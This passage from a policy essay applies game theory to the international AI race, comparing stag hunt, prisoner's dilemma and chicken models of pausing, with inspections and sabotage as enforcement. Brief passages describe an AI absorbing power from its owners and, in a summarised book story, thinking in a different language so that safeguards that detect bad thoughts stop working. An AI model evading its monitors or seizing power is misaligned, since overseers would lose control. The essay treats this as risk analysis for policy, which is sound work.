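Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", their name for a stag hunt. Their illustration sets R, T, P and S at 10, 2, 1 and 0. (Their table lists the column player's payoff first. In the usual order, the same table would make holding dominant.)

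But believing in a decisive advantage also makes the prize bigger, so the belief could raise T as easily as lower it. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Their conclusion depends instead on assuming that states care about survival and not about dominance. Such a state values winning mainly as protection against losing, and a reliable pause gives the same protection without the risk of losing control. A state that wants dominance for its own sake has to weigh the prize against that risk.

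### How likely must loss of control be?

In August 2026 Vaughn Papenhausen, who teaches philosophy, published a model that does this weighing in the essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which replies to Aschenbrenner and to Hunter Ash, another advocate of racing. Aschenbrenner thinks arms control would be extremely unstable because "breakout" from a treaty is too easy and too tempting. Ash thinks nuclear deterrence has no equivalent in AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without firing them, and can fire back if attacked. With AGI, building and firing are the same act, so a state that held back cannot retaliate against one that succeeds. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

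Papenhausen agrees that building nuclear weapons was a prisoner's dilemma but treats launching them as a stag hunt. In the essay's example, each side gets 0 if neither strikes, −2 if it alone strikes, −4 if both strike, and −5 if only the other side strikes. Each side prefers peace but would rather strike than wait if it expects an attack. The AI race can have the same structure even though nobody can retaliate, because a developer who builds alone may be destroyed by its own AI.

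The model has four quantities. W is the payoff from winning with an AI under control, and L is the payoff from losing to a rival who controls its AI. D, for doom, is what both sides get if the winner loses control, which happens with probability p. The first AI settles the outcome, and if both sides race, each is equally likely to build it. If neither builds, nothing changes and both get 0. The four payoffs are then:

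- T = (1 − p)W + pD
- R = 0
- P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 + pD
- S = (1 − p)L + pD

Both players holding is an equilibrium if T is below zero. Since D is negative, that means (1 − p)W must be less than p|D|, where |D| is the size of the harm. Rearranging gives the threshold:

p > W/(W + |D|)

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 per cent, close to Ash's figure. It falls to 10 per cent if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Above the threshold the game is a stag hunt, because P exceeds S by (1 − p)(W − L)/2, which is positive if there is any chance of control.

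L does not appear in the threshold because, in Papenhausen's model, nobody builds while both players hold, so nobody can lose. Fear of defeat then gives a player no reason to leave a pause that the rival is keeping. "Hold" has a different meaning in the RAND model, where one country still loses when both hold, and each can reduce that danger by speeding up. In that model, fear of losing can produce a prisoner's dilemma just as ambition can.

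L can still affect the game when the risk is low. The essay usually assumes that a loser loses as much as a winner gains. If instead W is 3, L is −1 and D is −9, the average racer gains when the risk is below 10 per cent, and the game is a deadlock. It is a prisoner's dilemma between 10 and 25 per cent and a stag hunt above 25 per cent.

Papenhausen argues that the heads of the leading AI companies acknowledge a risk of doom large enough to make a pause feasible. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it probably non-negligible. These statements support the argument only if doom is bad enough compared with winning. If the risk is 10 per cent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the payoff for racing while the rival holds (T) equals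 the payoff when both hold (R). A player would then hold only if it were certain that its rival would too.

### How much trust a pause requires

Suppose player A thinks B will hold with probability h. On average, A gets hR + (1 − h)S by holding and hT + (1 − h)P by racing. Holding is better when h(R − T) exceeds (1 − h)(P − S), so the required trust is:

(P − S)/((R − T) + (P − S))

R − T is what a player loses by racing against a rival who holds. P − S is what it loses by holding against a rival who races. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, the model gives these results:

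| Chance of losing control | T | R | P | S | Game | Required trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.50 | 0 | −0.45 | −1.40 | Prisoner's dilemma | No amount is enough |
| 12% | −0.20 | 0 | −1.08 | −1.96 | Stag hunt | 81% |
| 20% | −1.00 | 0 | −1.80 | −2.60 | Stag hunt | 44% |
| 50% | −4.00 | 0 | −4.50 | −5.00 | Stag hunt | 11% |

Just above the threshold, a pause is stable but fragile. At a 12 per cent risk, a government should still race even if it is three-quarters sure that its rival will pause. At a 50 per cent risk, it should pause if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too.

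At a 20 per cent risk, making a loss worse by lowering L from −1 to −3 leaves T and R unchanged, so the game is still a stag hunt. But S drops to −4.2 and P to −2.6, which raises the required trust from 44 to 62 per cent. Ash's worry about having no answer to a rival's AI is therefore a sound reason to demand more assurance before pausing, but it does not make the race a prisoner's dilemma.

The same example shows the limits of a rule that Katzke and Futerman propose. They say that the required trust falls as the gap between the two equilibria (R and P) widens, so even poor verification would be enough in such a dangerous race. When L drops to −3, however, the gap widens from 1.8 to 2.6 and the required trust rises. The rule works when the extra danger comes from loss of control, but can fail when the danger comes from defeat. Katzke and Futerman assume that states dread both equally, and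 setting L equal to D, at −9, raises the required trust at a 20 per cent risk to 80 per cent.

In the paper's own example, which gives a similar answer, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the risk of losing control of it at 10 per cent. If it holds off, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own system, however the Chinese project turns out. A state that cares only about survival would build, since 10 per cent is less than 20. It would hold off only if the chance that China builds fell below 10 per cent, so the required trust that China will not build is 90 per cent.

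### Promises and the safer move

A player who has no idea what its rival will do might assume that either move is equally likely. In a symmetric game with two moves, the equilibrium whose move does better on that assumption is called risk-dominant, a term from John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Holding is risk-dominant when the required trust is below one half. With W = 1, L = −1 and D = −9, the risk must exceed 18 per cent for that to happen. Between 10 and 18 per cent, both players prefer the pause and would keep to it if sure of each other, but racing is safer for a player who is unsure. If L is −3, this range runs from 10 to 25 per cent. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people choose the safer move or the better equilibrium.

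Talking may not lead both sides to hold, even though both want that outcome, as the game theorist Robert Aumann showed in 1990. In his example, R, T, P and S are 9, 8, 7 and 0. A player who intends to race gets 8 if the rival holds and 7 if the rival races. That player therefore has reason to promise restraint, just as one who intends to hold does, so the rival learns nothing from the promise.

The same is true of the AI race. At a 20 per cent risk, with L back at −1, a player who races gets −1 if the rival holds and −1.8 if the rival races too, so it gains 0.8 if the rival believes its false promise to hold. Any government or company would therefore say it was ready to pause if others were, whatever it planned to do.

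A promise is still more useful here than in a prisoner's dilemma. If A is sure that B believes the promise and will hold, A gets 0 by keeping it and −1 by breaking it. But A may doubt that B believes it, expect B to race out of suspicion, and race as well. Katzke and Futerman go too far when they suggest that two states could trust each other simply by showing that they were both rational, because a rational state races if it expects its rival to race.

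### When the prize seems worth the risk

A pause is stable in this model only if doom is bad enough compared with winning, and some people may not think it is. One commenter on Papenhausen's essay argued that winning could mean shaping the whole future according to one's own values, which might be as good as extinction is bad. The commenter also pointed out that fast progress could determine whether an individual leader dies of old age or lives more or less forever. Grace had noticed the same motive among people who believe in such a future, since waiting might not harm later generations but would deprive the present one of its chance to live that long.

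If a leader values the prize at 9 and doom at −9, the threshold rises from 10 to 50 per cent. A leader who expects to die soon anyway may also see doom as less bad. If he values it at −3, with the prize still at 9, the threshold is 75 per cent. Papenhausen replies that most government decision-makers don't take life extension into account, but concedes that the heads of AI companies might well do so. The race between companies could then be a prisoner's dilemma while the race between states is a stag hunt, even if everyone agrees on the risk.

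Some comments on the essay favour a pause, since a rival who wins with a controllable AI is unlikely to wipe out the losers and may share many of their values. If losing is worth 0 instead of −1, the required trust at a 20 per cent risk falls from 44 to 29 per cent. Grace asks whether foreign values would be worse than local ones once either side had controlled its AI. The friends Grace argued with replied that a more foolish winner might lock in a badly considered version of its values forever.

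Officials may also fear defeat more than catastrophe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials who find it unacceptable to fall behind a rival could tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. Katzke and Futerman recount that the physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view. When there were fears that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, he said that Nazi slavery would be better than a chance of ending humanity.

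Officials who agree with the slogan would put L below D. If L is −18 and D is −9, the threshold for a stable pause is still 10 per cent, because a government cannot lose to a rival that holds. But the required trust at a 20 per cent risk rises to 88 per cent. A pause between such governments could last, though a small amount of suspicion would end it.

In other models, fear of the rival rules out a stable pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes a world of "preemption" in which both states may expect a mutual race to end in catastrophe, but each fears the other's first-mover advantage more. A race is then the only stable outcome.

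### The suicide region

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, argues that a shared danger cancels out when leading is compared with following. Its model compares the two positions just before someone deploys AGI. The leader pays the cost of deployment and collects the prize if the AI stays under control. The follower pays nothing and, in a winner-takes-all race, gets nothing. If control fails, both suffer the same harm.

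Suppose the chance of keeping control is 80 per cent, the cost of deployment is 1, the harm from losing control is 9 and the prize is 2.

- Leader: 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 9 − 1 = −1.2
- Follower: −0.2 × 9 = −1.8

The leader expects to lose 1.2 but deploys anyway, because following is worse. Leading beats following for any prize above 1.25, but deployment has a positive expected value only above 3.5. Tan calls the range between these figures the "suicide region". If the harm rises from 9 to 90, the lower limit stays at 1.25 and the upper limit rises to 23.75. Greater harm therefore widens the range of prizes for which rational players deploy at an expected loss.

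Tan's model leaves out R. He says it begins with the rival already accelerating, whereas the RAND model describes the time before a race, when both sides can still choose restraint. If the rival might still hold back, the size of the harm matters a great deal. In Papenhausen's model with a 20 per cent risk, making doom ten times worse cuts the required trust from 44 per cent to about 4 per cent.

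Tan's example leaves out R, the payoff to each side if neither deploys. With R at 0, the game is a stag hunt throughout the suicide region. Deploying alone has a negative value there, so T is below R, but racing still beats following. Players who deploy at an expected loss are in the stag hunt's bad equilibrium, and each would prefer to hold if it could expect the other to do the same. A larger harm widens the suicide region, and it widens the range of prizes over which a pause would be stable by exactly the same amount.

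Tan cites as support that the race between the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while researchers were warning of existential risk. But the race would also accelerate if the leaders of both countries thought the risk was small, or if they were in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma.

Tan also assumes that a follower can do nothing about the danger. Grace questions this with a spreadsheet model in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety, and half of one side's safety work also benefits the other. In one of her examples, uncontrolled AI has a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in something mediocre. The rival puts everything into speed, so a player who puts everything into safety is sure to come second. The player's best move is still to work only on safety, because this gets the rival halfway to a safe AI. Against a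 rival who races, yielding can therefore be better than racing (S above P) if the player who yields does research that the winner will use. Grace doubts that the spreadsheet is very accurate, but thinks it is better than the intuitions that favour a race.

### Assurance before punishment

Katzke and Futerman see the race as a stag hunt, so they conclude that states would need little enforcement and would mainly need evidence about each other. They contrast this view with Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal that countries should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre.

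The evidence doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose A is 60 per cent confident that B will hold, and inspectors would catch B racing four times in five. If they find nothing, A's confidence rises to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2), or 88 per cent, which exceeds the 81 per cent needed for a pause at a 12 per cent risk. If the inspectors would catch B only half the time, finding nothing raises A's confidence to 75 per cent, which is too low at a 12 per cent risk but more than enough at 20 per cent. B needs similar evidence about A, and each has to know that the other has been reassured, or the suspicion returns.

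Inspections can also expose military secrets, and Katzke and Futerman cite Coe and Vaynman, who argue that this is why arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman expect the problem to be manageable for superintelligence, because a project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and that a state could keep separate from its military computing. They admit that control would be harder if developers could spread training across many sites or use far fewer chips. Self-improvement could be even harder to recognise, because a data centre where AI systems design their successors may look the same from outside as one that serves customers.

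*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) shows that inspection can change payoffs as well as beliefs. Aarne and Petrie propose AI chips with a built-in processor that can prove what the chip has done or block forbidden uses. In their model, keeping an agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth U, and both defeat and catastrophe are worth 0. If a state secretly breaks the agreement, an open race begins once its rival finds out. If the state wins that race with probability w, and the race ends in catastrophe with probability p, breaking the agreement is worth U(1 − p)w. The agreement is stable if this is less than 1.

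With U at 1.5 and p at 10 per cent, a state would need a better than 74 per cent chance of winning before a breach paid. Fast detection keeps w near one half, because the rival can respond before the cheat has built up a lead. If U is 2, the limit drops to 56 per cent, so a more ambitious state needs quicker inspectors. Above a one-in-three risk of catastrophe, a breach would not pay at U = 1.5 even for a state certain of winning. (Aarne and Petrie print this threshold as 1/U, but their inequality implies 1 − 1/U.)

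They defend the 10 per cent figure with a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of outcomes as bad as extinction. An uncoordinated race would presumably carry a higher risk. They also concede that states would probably prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AI, which makes a breach more tempting. If defeat is worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit falls from 74 per cent to 68 per cent.

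Chips that only report what they do would leave each side with computing power it could turn to racing as soon as the agreement failed. Chips that block forbidden work would make cheating harder, but a state that found a way around the block could race while its rival's chips stayed locked, and w would be high.

Penalties can still help, and they can be smaller than in a prisoner's dilemma. At a 12 per cent risk in Papenhausen's model, a reliable penalty of 0.4 for racing lowers the required trust from 81 to 44 per cent. At a 5 per cent risk, the same penalty would leave T above R, and no amount of trust would be enough to sustain the pause. A promise to share the prize also reduces the trust required, because losing would be less bad. If the winner returned half its gains, so that W is 0.5 and L is −0.5, the required trust at a 20 per cent risk would fall from 44 to 22 per cent.

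Aumann's objection suggests that states should begin with inspections rather than declarations. A state can declare that it will hold whether or not it means it. Opening a data centre to inspectors gives its rival better reason for trust, because inspections do little harm to a state that intends to hold but may end the whole project of one that intends to race. Aarne and Petrie recommend something similar after a breach. The offender could accept more intrusive inspections for a time, since the discovery of one secret data centre would make its rival suspect others.

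## When a second racer adds to the danger

The RAND model and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* both assume that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. On this assumption, holding back while a rival races can't make the world safer, and its payoff (S) stays below the payoff when both race (P). But two hurried projects may well be more dangerous than one. If the added danger is large enough, it is better to hold back when a rival races, and the game becomes chicken or harmony.

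### Conitzer's two models

In October 2026 Conitzer took part in a meeting on recursive self-improvement organised by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. One framing of the problem there was a prisoner's dilemma, but some participants, including Geoffrey Irving, thought the label was wrong. In an article the following month, Conitzer used a small model to work out when the label is right.

Two players each decide whether to start a self-improvement process. Starting one gives only that player a benefit of 1 but does expected damage r to both. If neither starts, both get 0.

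In the first version the damage adds up, so two projects do 2r of damage to each player. T is then 1 − r, P is 1 − 2r and S is −r.

| Damage per project | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1/4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 | Deadlock |
| r = 3/4 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| r = 3/2 | −0.50 | 0 | −2.00 | −1.50 | Harmony |

Starting a project adds 1 to a player's payoff and subtracts r, whatever the rival does. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy when r is below 1, and holding is when r is above 1. Since neither player's best move depends on the rival's, the game can't be a stag hunt or chicken. It is a prisoner's dilemma when r is between ½ and 1, because a project is then worth its risk to the builder but not to the two players together. Conitzer thinks most people at the meeting would have put r much higher than 3/2.

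He sets the value of a rival's success at zero and writes that a positive or negative value would not matter for his argument. This value doesn't affect which move is dominant, but it can affect whether the players regret the result. Suppose r is 1/4 and a rival's success is worth −1 to a player. T is still 0.75, but P drops to −0.5 and S to −1.25, so the deadlock becomes a prisoner's dilemma. So two governments that both think the danger is small could still benefit from a treaty if each minds the other's success enough.

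In Conitzer's second version, either every self-improvement process ends humanity or none does, and nobody knows which. Two projects are therefore no more dangerous than one, so P and T both equal 1 − r. When r is 3/2, T and P are −0.5, S is −1.5 and R is 0, which makes the game a stag hunt. This version can't produce a prisoner's dilemma, because whenever racing alone beats mutual restraint, racing together does too, and the game is a deadlock.

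### The flammable house

Conitzer illustrates the stag hunt with a story about two tenants who rent the two halves of a house that may be built of extremely flammable materials. Both tenants like candles. If the materials are flammable, a candle in either half will burn down the whole house and everything the tenants own, though the tenants will escape. The risk is high enough that a tenant living there alone would never light one. But if one tenant lights candles, the other gains no safety by not lighting them, so both lighting candles is an equilibrium.

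This equilibrium seems crazy to Conitzer, and his best explanation for it is habit. The tenants have always used tiny candles, which give off too little heat to start a fire. Then one day only very large candles are available, and each tenant still expects the other to light one despite the new danger. Conitzer suggests that AI developers may similarly be so used to everyone pushing ahead with less ambitious methods that they expect everyone to push ahead with self-improvement too.

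If he is right, the developers formed their expectations in a different game. While the candles were small, lighting one was the best move whatever the neighbour did, so the tenants' past behaviour is little evidence of what they would do with large ones. But neither tenant has ever seen the other do anything but light a candle. In this version of the model the required trust is 1/r, which is 67 per cent at r = 3/2 and 33 per cent at r = 3. A serious accident or a joint declaration backed by inspection might supply that trust quickly, if both sides saw it and knew the other had seen it.

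Conitzer is guessing that habit drives developers and has no evidence for it. A developer who thinks r is below 1 would also race, and no change in expectations would stop it. Conitzer also admits that there may be no single moment when a developer "presses the button", although the players could create one by agreeing on a red line. Without a red line, the candles might grow slightly every month, and nobody would know when to stop.

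### Between no added damage and double damage

Conitzer suspects that the right model lies somewhere between his two versions, but he doesn't work it out. A simple extension, which is not in his article, covers the cases in between and beyond. Let a second project add k times the damage of the first, so that the joint damage is (1 + k)r. His second version has k = 0 and his first has k = 1. T is still 1 − r, R is 0 and S is −r, but P is now 1 − (1 + k)r. The three comparisons become:

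- T exceeds R if r is below 1.
- P exceeds S if r is below 1/k, because a player who joins the race gains 1 and adds kr to the damage it suffers.
- P exceeds R if r is below 1/(1 + k).

| Added damage | Deadlock | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken | Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | r below 1 | Never | r above 1 | Never | Never |
| k = 0.5 | r below 0.67 | 0.67 to 1 | 1 to 2 | Never | r above 2 |
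| k = 1 | r below 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | Never | Never | r above 1 |
| k = 2 | r below 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.5 | Never | 0.5 to 1 | r above 1 |

As the damage grows with k at 0.5, the game is a deadlock until r reaches 2/3, a prisoner's dilemma until 1, a stag hunt until 2, and harmony after that. Added danger also makes a pause easier to keep. At r = 3/2, the required trust is 67 per cent if the second project adds no damage, but only 33 per cent if it adds half as much as the first. A player that suspects its rival of racing has less reason to race too if doing so would put it in more danger.

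Chicken appears only when k is greater than 1, meaning the second project adds more damage than the first. With k = 2 and r = 0.75, for example, T is 0.25, R is 0, S is −0.75 and P is −1.25. Each player would like to build alone, but would rather yield than have both build.

Two separate risks of the same catastrophe don't add up to that much. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a race between several powers "global Russian roulette". Suppose two players each spin a six-chamber revolver with one bullet and pull the trigger once, and either shot would kill them both. The chance of death is 17 per cent with one player and 31 per cent with two, so k is 0.83. In general, if each project has an independent chance p of ending in catastrophe, k is 1 − p, because the second project adds no risk in cases where the first would already end in catastrophe. If both projects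 would fail through the same flaw, k is closer to zero. For k to exceed 1, each project has to make the other more dangerous.

### How a rival could make a project more dangerous

Competition could do this by reducing the time developers spend on safety. Suppose a project carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe if its developer has no close rival and 25 per cent if it has one. If the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe in a mutual race is 44 per cent and k is about 3.4. If the two projects share the same flaws, the joint risk is 25 per cent and k is 1.5. The game can be chicken in both cases, when r is between 0.3 and 1 in the first and between 0.67 and 1 in the second.

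Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain how a close rival would make AI safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for whether a system has become too capable to handle safely. A warning from these tests is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a developer with a rival just behind it may feel unable to. A race therefore reduces the value of existing safety research and leaves less time for new research. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, a race would also make it much harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety research.

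*Information Hazards in AI Races*, a working paper with a formal model, finds that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser's effect on safety is larger relative to the winner's. The paper attributes this to moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when others bear part of the harm.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also describe the opposite view, that most of the danger exists as soon as one side races and a second racer adds only slightly to it. This would be true if the first racer hurried whether or not the second one raced. A government that suspects its rival of running a secret project will not slow down just because the rival claims to have stopped. If one side yields, the remaining project becomes safer only if its developer can see that nobody is close behind and uses the time to be careful.

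Racing together could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe three ways in which advanced AI could upset nuclear deterrence, apart from the risk of a preventive war. Swarms of autonomous weapons could attack command centres or the nuclear weapons themselves. AI-based intelligence could locate submarines and missile launchers, making each side fear a disarming strike. Faster military decisions would leave less time to use the hotline. They think a race makes all of this worse because it raises tension and shortens the time for negotiation.

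Role-playing exercises provide some evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), written by the facilitators of Intelligence Rising, a strategy game about AI development, reports that even strong safety efforts frequently failed in the endgame, when states that had fallen behind started a conflict to prevent a rival from locking in its dominance. Players in a game risk nothing real, so actual governments would probably be more cautious. The danger of war also lowers S as well as P, because a state that yields falls behind by choice and may later want to fight for the same reason, so the pattern favours yielding less clearly than it may seem to.

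A guarantee could remove that motive. After years of running the game, the facilitators, who live in Britain and the United States, became more willing to accept a Chinese victory, especially if an agreement protected the autonomy of Western states. Such an agreement raises S, and if S rises above P, a state will no longer race merely because its rival does.

### Who calls the AI race chicken?

Few writers describe the race as chicken. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of game-theoretic safety tests, classes capability races as prisoner's dilemmas and keeps chicken for brinkmanship, in which each side raises the risk of disaster to make the other back down. The press also calls the race a prisoner's dilemma, as in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). RAND's researchers mention chicken only to set it aside. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes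 a scenario in which one state holds back while the other races, but this happens because the two differ in strength.

*A Theory of International AI Coordination* (2018), an essay in the *Yale Review of International Studies*, contains a worked example. Two states can join a regime that develops AI jointly and shares the benefits equally. A beneficial AI is worth 10, and a harmful one does 9 units of harm to each state. The regime has a 90 per cent chance of producing a beneficial AI, compared with 50 per cent for a state working alone. The resulting payoffs are T = 4.1, R = 3.6, S = −0.9 and P = −4.

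In this example, each state keeps its share of the regime's benefits, worth 4.5, even after one of them defects. If the regime instead collapsed as soon as one state defected, it would bring neither benefit nor harm. T would fall to 0.5 and S to −4.5, and the game would be a stag hunt. If the regime expelled only the defector, T would be −0.4 and S would stay at −0.9, and holding would be the dominant move. The game therefore depends on what happens to the regime after a defection.

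Sharing can also produce chicken in Conitzer's model. Suppose damage adds up (k = 1), r is 0.75, and a player who doesn't build receives half the benefit of the rival's AI. S rises from −0.75 to −0.25, while T, R and P stay at 0.25, 0 and −0.5. When the rival builds, the other player now has less reason to add a second project to the danger. This assumes that a player with its own AI gains nothing from the rival's. If it also received half the benefit of the rival's AI, P would rise by the same amount as S, to 0, and racing would still be the dominant move.

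According to the 2018 essay, chicken will probably be rare in AI development. It could arise if both states have built a superintelligence but neither has released it or knows whether it is safe. The essay describes development before that point as gradual, with many chances for the states to coordinate.

Another objection is that yielding doesn't make a player safe. *Evolutionary games on graphs* quotes Bertrand Russell's 1959 description of the driving contest, in which the driver who swerves becomes "an object of contempt". That driver survives, but the safety of a country that yields in the AI race still depends on its rival's ability to control the AI.

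*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* takes this objection further by comparing the AI race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear power that waits will survive as long as its threat to retaliate is credible, so the more destructive a war would be, the less attractive a first strike becomes. Tan argues that in the AI race a greater harm deters nobody, because waiting does nothing to prevent a catastrophe. This contrast holds only if k is zero. If a second project adds to the danger, staying out reduces the risk, and a greater harm gives a player more reason to stay out.

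### What chicken would mean for a pause

Inspections that confirm a rival is pausing make a stag hunt safer, but in chicken they can end the pause by showing a player that it can race alone and win. Racing alone is worth 0.25 (T) and a joint pause is worth 0 (R), so each side would leave a pause that it trusted the other to keep. One side would then build and the other would yield. That is less dangerous than a mutual race, but the pause is over and the side that yields gets −0.75.

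If neither side knows which of them will yield, each may race some of the time. In the example with k = 2 and r = 0.75, let h be the probability that B holds. A's expected payoff is 0.25h − 1.25(1 − h) from racing and −0.75(1 − h) from holding. These are equal when h is 2/3, so in the mixed equilibrium each player races one time in three. Both race in one case out of nine, both hold in four, and one races alone in the other four. Each player's average payoff is −0.25, compared with 0 if both held.

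If k rises to 4, a mutual race does much more damage. Each player then races only one time in nine, both race in one case out of 81, and the average loss shrinks to 0.08. Advocates of deterrence hope for this effect, in which greater danger makes both sides more careful. Governments don't choose at random, but the probabilities can represent each side's uncertainty about whether the other will race. A government that misjudged its rival would suffer damage of 3.75, compared with 2.25 at the lower k.

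A player can do better than this by committing first, like the driver who throws away the steering wheel. A might sign contracts for data centres that it can't cancel, or pass a law that forbids its own government to agree to a pause. Such a commitment only works if B sees it before making its own. It also leaves A unable to stop if the danger turns out to be greater than A thought.

Bluffing is easier than committing. Kenney (2023) points out in *Physics Breakthrough Disproves Fundamental Assumptions of the Chicago School* that chicken encourages a player to seem suicidal and irrational enough to crash. A developer in this game gains by appearing not to care about loss of control, while in a stag hunt every player gains by seeming ready to hold back. Public statements are therefore poor evidence of what developers believe in either game, because they can understate concern about loss of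 control in chicken and overstate readiness to hold back in a stag hunt.

*Elements of Game Theory* (2015) notes that refusing to play chicken against an insistent opponent has the same effect as swerving. In the same way, a country that stays out of the race yields to its rival, which can then build self-improving AI alone.

*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) describes one way two players could both hold back without outside help. If they are in identical positions and each knows the other will reason the same way, each can choose the policy that is best when both follow it. In chicken, that policy is to hold whenever 2R is at least T + S. The example meets this condition, since 2R is 0 and T + S is −0.5. But real rivals are not identical, and a player that has already seen its rival commit has no reason to expect the rival to match its choice.

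Otherwise a pause needs outside support. A reliable penalty of slightly more than 0.25 for racing would bring T below R. Since each player already prefers yielding to a mutual race, holding would then be the dominant move, and neither side would have to trust the other. The penalty is small in this example, but someone has to impose it on a country that has committed itself to ignoring threats.

### Sabotage as the penalty

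Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could verify the other's compliance. They expect the threat of sabotage to restrain states instead. A state could bribe an insider to tamper with the training data, corrupt the model's weights, attack a data centre's cooling system or, as a last resort, fire missiles at it. A data centre could be built underground for protection, but they estimate that this would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and could bring the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

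An invented example shows how the threat changes the payoffs. It starts from Conitzer's prisoner's dilemma, in which damage adds up and r is 0.75. Each side attacks any project the other starts. A successful attack stops the project, which then brings no benefit and does no damage, but the owner loses the 0.2 it has spent. If both sides race, their attacks on each other may escalate, which lowers each side's expected payoff by 0.5.

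| Chance that an attack works | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.25 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.75 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | 0.16 | 0 | −0.94 | −0.60 | Chicken |
| 80% | −0.11 | 0 | −0.76 | −0.15 | Harmony |

The threat lowers T because the racer may lose its project. It also lowers P, because escalation does more harm than stopping some dangerous projects prevents. S rises because a state that holds can now defend itself. R stays at 0 as long as nobody attacks a rival who holds. In Root's one-shot game, by contrast, each country sabotages the other whether or not the other holds.

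Strong sabotage makes holding the best move for both states. With weak sabotage, each state still wants to race alone, and a mutual race is worse than before. How well sabotage works also affects whether a state would carry out its threat. If sabotage is 80 per cent effective, an attack reduces the holder's expected damage from 0.75 to 0.15, so it is worth making if the holder expects to lose less than 0.6 by attacking, including through retaliation. If sabotage is 20 per cent effective, that expected loss would have to be below 0.15.

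Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give reasons to expect the chance of success to fall. Large projects will have better security, and they may use many AI systems to find and fix weaknesses. Missiles might then be the only effective weapon left. In the example, a fall from 80 to 20 per cent would turn harmony into chicken, perhaps without either government noticing at the time. They add that the threat works only on a state that already believes its rivals would carry it out.

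The confrontation over an attack can itself be a game of chicken. The racing state hopes its rival will be too frightened of war to attack, and the rival hopes the racing state will stop when threatened. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree beforehand on the steps of escalation, build data centres far from cities, and promise not to fortify them. They also suggest inspections, so that a state doesn't attack a data centre that only serves consumers. These measures make the threat clearer and a mistake less likely, but they require much of the cooperation that sabotage is supposed to replace.

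### If every builder loses

Some people think neither threats nor treaties would be necessary if governments and companies understood their own interests. Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AI itself will inevitably win the race. In his view, a superhuman AI would absorb power instead of giving it to its owner, so those who race to gain power are making a mistake. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares state a similar position in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In the book's story, as Conitzer describes it, the AI comes to think in something like a different language, so safeguards designed to detect bad thoughts no longer work.

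If building is bad for the builder, R exceeds T and a pause is stable. For the game to be Harmony, holding must also be the best reply to a rival who races. If a second project adds no danger, even a small chance of winning is a reason to join a rival's race, so the game is still a stag hunt. The exception is when doom is certain, because the player then dies whether or not it joins.

But even a small added danger is enough for harmony if the catastrophe is bad enough. Suppose extinction is 100 times as bad as the prize is good, and a single project carries a 20 per cent risk, so that r is 20. If a second project adds more than one percentage point to the risk, its builder expects to lose more than it can gain. Hendrycks and colleagues report that the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere with the first atomic test at three in a million. Someone who would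 accept no more than that risk to win an AI race must think extinction more than 300,000 times as bad as winning is good, and would refuse to join almost any race, whatever the rival did.

A race can happen even if this view is right, because people act on the payoffs they believe in. Aguirre says that companies see a chance to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output and that governments fear a rival's decisive advantage. He thinks these motives are real but misguided. The first remedy is therefore persuasion, and he expects the political will to come from a wider understanding of what developers are building. He also wants hard limits on the computing power used to train and run AI, and strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems. Well-informed players in a true game of harmony wouldn't need these limits, but the limits would protect everyone from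 a developer who had misjudged the danger.

Aguirre's other proposal would reduce the gain from building self-improving AI. He wants developers to build "Tool AI", which can be very capable but does not combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He expects such tools to provide much of what people want from AI, including progress in medicine and science. If they supplied 40 per cent of the benefit in Conitzer's model, a self-improving AI would add only 0.6, and building one alone would be a losing move once r exceeded 0.6 rather than 1. A government could accept that argument for a pause without believing that every builder is doomed.

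## When the rivals differ in strength or in beliefs about the risk

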